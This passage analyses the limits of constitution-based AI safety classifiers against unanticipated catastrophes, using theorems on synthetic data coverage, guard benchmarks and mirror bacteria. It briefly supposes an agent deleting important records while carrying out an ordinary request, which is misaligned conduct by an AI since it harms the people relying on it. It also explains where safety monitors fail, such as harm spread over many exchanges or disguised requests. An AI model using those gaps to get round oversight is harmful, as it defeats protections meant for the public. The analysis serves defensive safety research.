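Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, turn this illustration into a theorem. They consider a classifier that chooses between two labels, and they split the distribution of real inputs into two parts:

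P = P(covered) + P(uncovered)

The uncovered part consists of real inputs in a region that the synthetic data generator reaches with probability zero. We can define a reversed rule that gives the opposite answer to the best possible labelling rule throughout that region and the same answer everywhere else.

Theorem 4 assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to include some classifier h that closely imitates the reversed rule. Specifically, h may disagree with it on at most a share ε of real inputs and at most a share ε of synthetic ones. Then:

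error of h on synthetic data ≤ lowest possible error + ε

error of h on uncovered real data ≥ highest possible error − ε

The reversed rule differs from the best rule only where there is no synthetic data, so both have the same error on synthetic data. In the uncovered region, the reversed rule always gives the less likely label, so no rule could do worse there. Since h differs from the reversed rule on at most a fraction ε of inputs, their errors differ by at most ε.

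For example, suppose that 2% of real requests are uncovered, every request has one clearly correct label, and ε is 0.1%. The developer's type of model then includes a classifier that gets at most 0.1% of synthetic examples wrong but mislabels at least 1.9% of real requests, which is 95% of the uncovered ones. Even unlimited synthetic data wouldn't distinguish it from a good classifier.

The theorem also assumes that an input has the same correct label whether it is real or synthetic, so labelling mistakes would be a further source of error. Rare harms need an especially small ε, because the theorem measures ε against all real inputs. If an unlisted catastrophe accounts for one request in a million, a classifier that imitates the reversed rule to within one in a thousand might still classify all those requests correctly. A large language model is probably flexible enough to imitate the rule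 more closely than that, but the theorem assumes this flexibility without proving it.

### When the generator could have written the example

Zero probability is a strict condition for text. A language model that samples freely gives almost every string some tiny probability, so hardly any request would count as uncovered. For this case, Odunlami and colleagues prove an upper bound on error instead. Let D be the average divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones on synthetic data, and let R be the largest ratio between how often an input occurs in reality and how often the generator produces it. Their proof gives:

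extra error on real data ≤ √(2 × R × D)

Suppose a type of request makes up one in a million real requests and one in a trillion synthetic ones. R is then at least a million, and D would have to be below about five billionths to guarantee less than 10% extra error, which is probably not achievable. Even a classifier that achieved it could miss every request of this type, because the bound applies to the average over all real requests.

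Counting examples leads to the same conclusion. If a generator wrote a certain harm once in a trillion tries, only about one in 800,000 datasets the size of Astroware's would contain it. So a harm can be possible for the generator to write and still be almost certain not to appear in the data.

### What ordinary training does

Many classifiers fit the synthetic data equally well, and the model's architecture, starting point and training method determine which one the developer gets. Odunlami and colleagues therefore don't claim that training will select the bad one.

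The researchers showed that a classifier can be accurate on synthetic images and still fail on real ones. They used four image generators to recreate photographs of big cats and bears, then trained classifiers on the synthetic images with correct labels and on real photographs with reversed labels. One resulting classifier misclassified at most 0.5% of the synthetic images but 99.25% of the real ones. It had to see the reversed labels to learn this, and the researchers say that normal training would almost certainly never produce such a model.

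They also trained 90 networks of many designs on synthetic images alone. Networks that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones, and for one generator, the error rate on synthetic images explained 92% of the variation in the error rate on real ones. But a separate network could tell real images from synthetic ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the two barely overlap. By the theorem's strict standard, most of the real photographs may not have been covered, but networks with ordinary training still did reasonably well on them.

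This result is more encouraging about changes in form than about changes in content. The researchers generated the synthetic images from captions of the photographs, so both sets showed the same animals. A closer parallel to an unlisted catastrophe would be an animal missing from the training images.

A simpler experiment shows that the effect of a gap in the training data can depend heavily on what is missing. The researchers trained small networks on points in a plane and gradually moved the synthetic points away from the real ones. When the synthetic points moved along the boundary between the two classes, typical networks still did much better than guessing. When the points moved across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training data and the networks' accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Partway through that second shift, some training runs still reached the highest possible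 accuracy, while others with the same set-up were already no more accurate than guessing.

### Harms close to a listed one

An unlisted harm should be easier to catch if it is close to a listed one, and Theorem 7 gives conditions under which this is certain. Let f be the classifier's score, positive for one label and negative for the other, and f* the corresponding true log-odds. Suppose that neither label is ever completely certain, and that f and f* change by at most L and L* per unit of distance. Each synthetic input x that the classifier labels correctly then protects every input closer than:

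r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L, |f*(x)| / L*)

Suppose f(x) is 4, L is 2, f*(x) is 3 and L* is 6. The two limits are then 4/2 = 2 and 3/6 = 0.5, and the protected radius is the smaller one, 0.5. The classifier's extra error on real data can't exceed the share of real inputs that lie outside every protected radius.

Safety classifiers are a difficult case because a tiny change of wording can make a harmless request harmful, such as adding "gas" to a request for a mustard recipe. L* is therefore huge, and the protected radii tiny, if distance means difference in wording. Astroware's paired examples, which keep the vocabulary and change the purpose, train its classifier to make these sharp distinctions. The radii could be much larger if distance means difference in meaning, but there is no agreed way to measure that difference or to set a limit on how quickly a language model's score changes.

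The theorem also does not account for what a model learned in pretraining, which comes from neither the constitution nor the synthetic data. A pretrained classifier may well be biased toward rule B before it sees a single example. Its mixed results on topics removed from training suggest that this knowledge sometimes helps. The structural argument therefore shows that a developer has no guarantee of catching unlisted catastrophes, which is a serious problem for a safeguard, but it does not show that the classifier must miss them.

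### Listing steps instead of weapons

Listing the means of causing harm in the constitution, as well as the ends, can improve a classifier's odds of catching an unanticipated threat. A new weapon may still require someone to obtain restricted materials, evade suppliers' checks, produce a substance in quantity and spread it over people. If the constitution covers those steps for any dangerous material, the classifier could catch a project without recognising the weapon.

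The chemical-weapons constitution of Sharma and colleagues already lists steps, but it restricts them to chemicals on the treaty's schedules. A classifier may not learn this restriction in practice, since questions about spreading two different poisons look much alike. If it did learn the restriction precisely, it would let through questions about unlisted poisons.

Removing the restriction would block a great deal of legitimate work, because people who design crop sprayers, inhalers and fire extinguishers also need to know how to disperse substances. A developer could block less of this work by exempting specialists it has vetted. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that the company may let users apply for adjusted safeguards in certain high-risk fields, and it mentions programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Such exemptions make a broad rule easier to tolerate, but they also weaken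 the safeguards on some users in the very fields where an unlisted harm might arise.

Long projects give a steps-based rule many chances. If a person sends 20 requests about an unlisted weapon and the classifier independently flags each with probability 10%, the chance of at least one flag is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

On average, however, the classifier blocks only two of the requests and the person gets 18 answers. The flags are useful mainly if they lead someone to review the account. The classifier's mistakes are also likely to be correlated, so the true chance of at least one flag could be much lower than 88%.

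Rules based on steps also reflect the weapons they were written for. A chemical has to reach each victim, so formulation and delivery take up much of the list. An organism that reproduces and spreads by itself might need very little of either.

### Default rules for the unfamiliar

A developer could instead set a default for anything that fits no category. Anthropic's rule against unintelligible exchanges and Astroware's catch-all category for general harm are examples.

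Both developers' training data probably teaches their classifiers to allow most unfamiliar content by default. *HaloGuard 1.0* explains that Astroware includes ordinary harmless examples partly to stop the classifier from treating unfamiliar or complex prompts as unsafe, which is a reasonable response to over-blocking.

The opposite default, flagging everything unfamiliar, would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 1% of them are unlike anything in the training data, and ten of those concern an unlisted catastrophe. The classifier would catch all ten, but it would produce 100,000 flags a day, of which only one in 10,000 would be correct. If every flag led to a refusal, the service would refuse 1% of exchanges, ten times the 0.1% limit that Cunningham and colleagues used on WildChat.

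Sending the unfamiliar exchanges to a second check, as Anthropic's 2026 system does with suspicious ones, would be much more practical. But the second check still has to find the ten dangerous exchanges among 100,000, and a classifier trained on the same constitution has no special ability to do that. People couldn't read 100,000 exchanges a day. A slower, more knowledgeable general-purpose model might manage it, but only if it could recognise dangers that aren't on the list.

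### One broad principle

A developer might try to replace the list with a principle such as "block anything that could help kill large numbers of people", which would be rule B stated directly.

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar with chat models rather than safety classifiers, training them to behave well using a principle that was roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest models became generally harmless and stopped expressing a desire for things like power, which suggested that a capable model can infer a good deal from a short instruction. More detailed principles still gave better control over specific harms.

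A principle doesn't supply the missing knowledge, though. A model generating training data from it would still tend to write about familiar weapons, and a guard model reading it directly would still have to recognise an unfamiliar danger on its own.

Recent guards have trouble with this even when instructed to watch a specific field. In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, a biotechnology software company, tested openly available guards on 73 biology problems. It asked the guards that accept written policies to flag biosecurity threats, and most did no better than chance. The best fixed result was 58%, for Llama Guard 4, and Nemotron scored only about 28%. With 73 problems, the 95% interval around 58% runs from roughly 47% to 69%, so even Llama Guard 4 may have been performing at chance.

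The guards missed many of the dangerous tasks, blocked legitimate research, and often gave the wrong reasons for their decisions. A guard that flags the right request for an irrelevant reason is unlikely to catch new dangers reliably. The test is one company's own, and it covers open guards, not Anthropic's classifiers. Still, if guards struggle to apply a broad instruction to threats that specialists can already describe, it would be optimistic to expect them to do well on threats nobody has described.

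### The guarded model as a second check

The guarded model might refuse a request that the classifier passes. It is usually larger, it receives the whole conversation, and its refusal training didn't come from the same narrow list.

How much protection the classifier adds to the model's own refusals depends on whether the two fail on the same requests. Suppose the classifier misses 70% of requests about unlisted catastrophes and the model answers 20%. If their failures are independent, 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the requests get through. If the classifier misses every request that the model is willing to answer, 20% get through, the same as without the classifier.

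When few people know about a danger, the classifier's failures probably overlap with the guarded model's. The guarded model refuses because it recognises harm, and both models learned from similar text. Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* is consistent with this. The overlap should be smaller when the guarded model knows much more than the classifier, but that advantage disappears if an attacker can get the guarded model to comply by disguising the request.

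### Which catastrophes are hardest to catch

"Unanticipated" covers several situations, and the structural argument applies to them with very different force.

| Type of case | What the classifier has to go on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A listed harm in a new form | Familiar content | It usually catches the harm |
| A new agent reached by listed steps | Familiar steps but an unfamiliar substance | It may catch some steps, especially if the rule isn't limited to named substances |
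| Harm spread over innocuous exchanges | Nothing alarming in any one exchange | It usually misses the harm, but a review of the user's whole activity may reveal it |
| Harm done by an agent's actions | Actions and their results, perhaps with no harmful request | The result depends on whether it reads the actions and has rules for them |
| A new mechanism with no shared vocabulary | Ordinary technical language | It is likely to miss the harm, and so are many reviewers |

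The first case is unanticipated only in the sense that nobody predicted the wording. It is also the case that red-teaming measures best.

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss harm spread over many exchanges, like the spam network that Clio found, even if the constitution names that kind of harm.

A classifier can miss an agent's harmful actions because of its scope as well as its constitution's wording. Astroware's classifier reads only prompts, so it can't detect damage that the model decides to do later. Most constitution entries also describe help that a person is seeking, but an agent could delete important records while carrying out an ordinary request, without anyone asking for the harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could update a constitution to cover misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, but their published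 constitution doesn't cover such models.

The last case is closest to the pessimist's concern. The classifier would have no familiar substance or step to detect, and testers might not recognise the danger even if they read the model's answer.

### Mirror bacteria as a dated test

Mirror bacteria are a useful test case for list-making because public discussion of the danger began at a fairly clear date. According to NTI's *Mirror Life Threats*, life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would reverse both. Because biological molecules fit together by shape, its molecules might not fit the systems that other living things use to detect and destroy microbes. Nobody has made a mirror organism, but scientists worry that one could spread without the usual checks.

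Mirror life became a widely discussed catastrophic risk only in December 2024, when a group of scientists published *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria: Feasibility and Risks*. Sharma and colleagues published their classifiers the following month. Most people writing a constitution in mid-2024 would have had no reason to include mirror life, even if they had consulted several biologists.

The wording of a broad category for biological weapons might have covered mirror bacteria, but the generating model would probably not have written any training examples about them. The category is also limited to people who want a weapon. A scientist might try to create mirror life out of curiosity or to make useful molecules, and an accidental release could be as dangerous as a deliberate one.

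Company policies still tend to focus on weapons and intentions. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces part of Anthropic's weapons rules, which prohibit developing biological weapons or their precursors and designing "other systems designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". The extract doesn't mention mirror life. Someone who planned to use it as a weapon would clearly break these rules, but a well-meaning researcher working on it might not.

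*Can Large Language Models Identify Novel Threats, Part 1* (2026) contrasts mirror life with the nerve agent VX. A model will refuse to help with VX precursors because VX is an officially recognised weapon. Mirror life has no such classification, so it is less obvious what a model should do. The post also discusses Kevin Esvelt's finding that advanced models could struggle to recognise mirror life as a serious threat, sometimes even with expert guidance.

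Esvelt ran his experiment just before the technical report became public. He asked biologists with graduate training to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of the bacterium *E. coli*. Ten could use a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two could use only web search. The two groups' results did not differ significantly. When one of the report's authors wrote the prompts, Sonnet reasoned correctly and scored 80 on the grading rubric, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5.

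The comparison is relevant because Sharma and colleagues built their chemical-weapons classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. A classifier built from a model that couldn't understand the danger even with an expert's help would have been unlikely to infer it from the request alone. Sonnet had enough knowledge to work it out, but apparently only when someone asked the right questions. The experiment was small, it tested reasoning rather than classification, and current models are much more capable, but it shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge without recognising a danger unprompted.

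The history of mirror bacteria is also somewhat encouraging, because specialists identified the danger before anyone could create it. That gives developers time to add a category, generate examples and retrain. But mirror bacteria are a favourable case because we know about them. A danger that specialists overlooked until someone caused it would be a much harder test, and a collection of timely warnings can't include one.

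### Known and novel weapons

When Anthropic assesses its models, it makes a related distinction between help with chemical or biological weapons that people have already developed (*CB-1*) and help with novel ones (*CB-2*). According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The summary lists real-time classifiers among the protections that Anthropic applied to Claude Mythos Preview after judging that the model had probably crossed this threshold. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 also has a separate threat model for non-novel weapons.

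A written list is well suited to CB-1, because experts can name known weapons and describe the steps involved, but it is much less suited to CB-2. If a model helped someone design a weapon that nobody had made before, the constitution could not have listed it, and coverage would depend on how closely it resembled known weapons.

So far, Anthropic has judged that its models remain below CB-2. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 again put the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the company treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5.

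These judgments lower the estimated risk from novel weapons, because a model that can't contribute much to one does less damage when its classifier fails to recognise it. But they don't cover every unlisted catastrophe. The constitution may omit a danger because its writers overlooked something in the published literature, and a model wouldn't need to invent anything to help with that danger.

If a model crossed CB-2, a developer could restrict a whole field instead of listing the weapons within it, much as Anthropic did with its first biology classifiers for Fable 5. A rule that broad can block a request even if no one understands why it is dangerous, as long as the danger arises in a field the developer thought to restrict.
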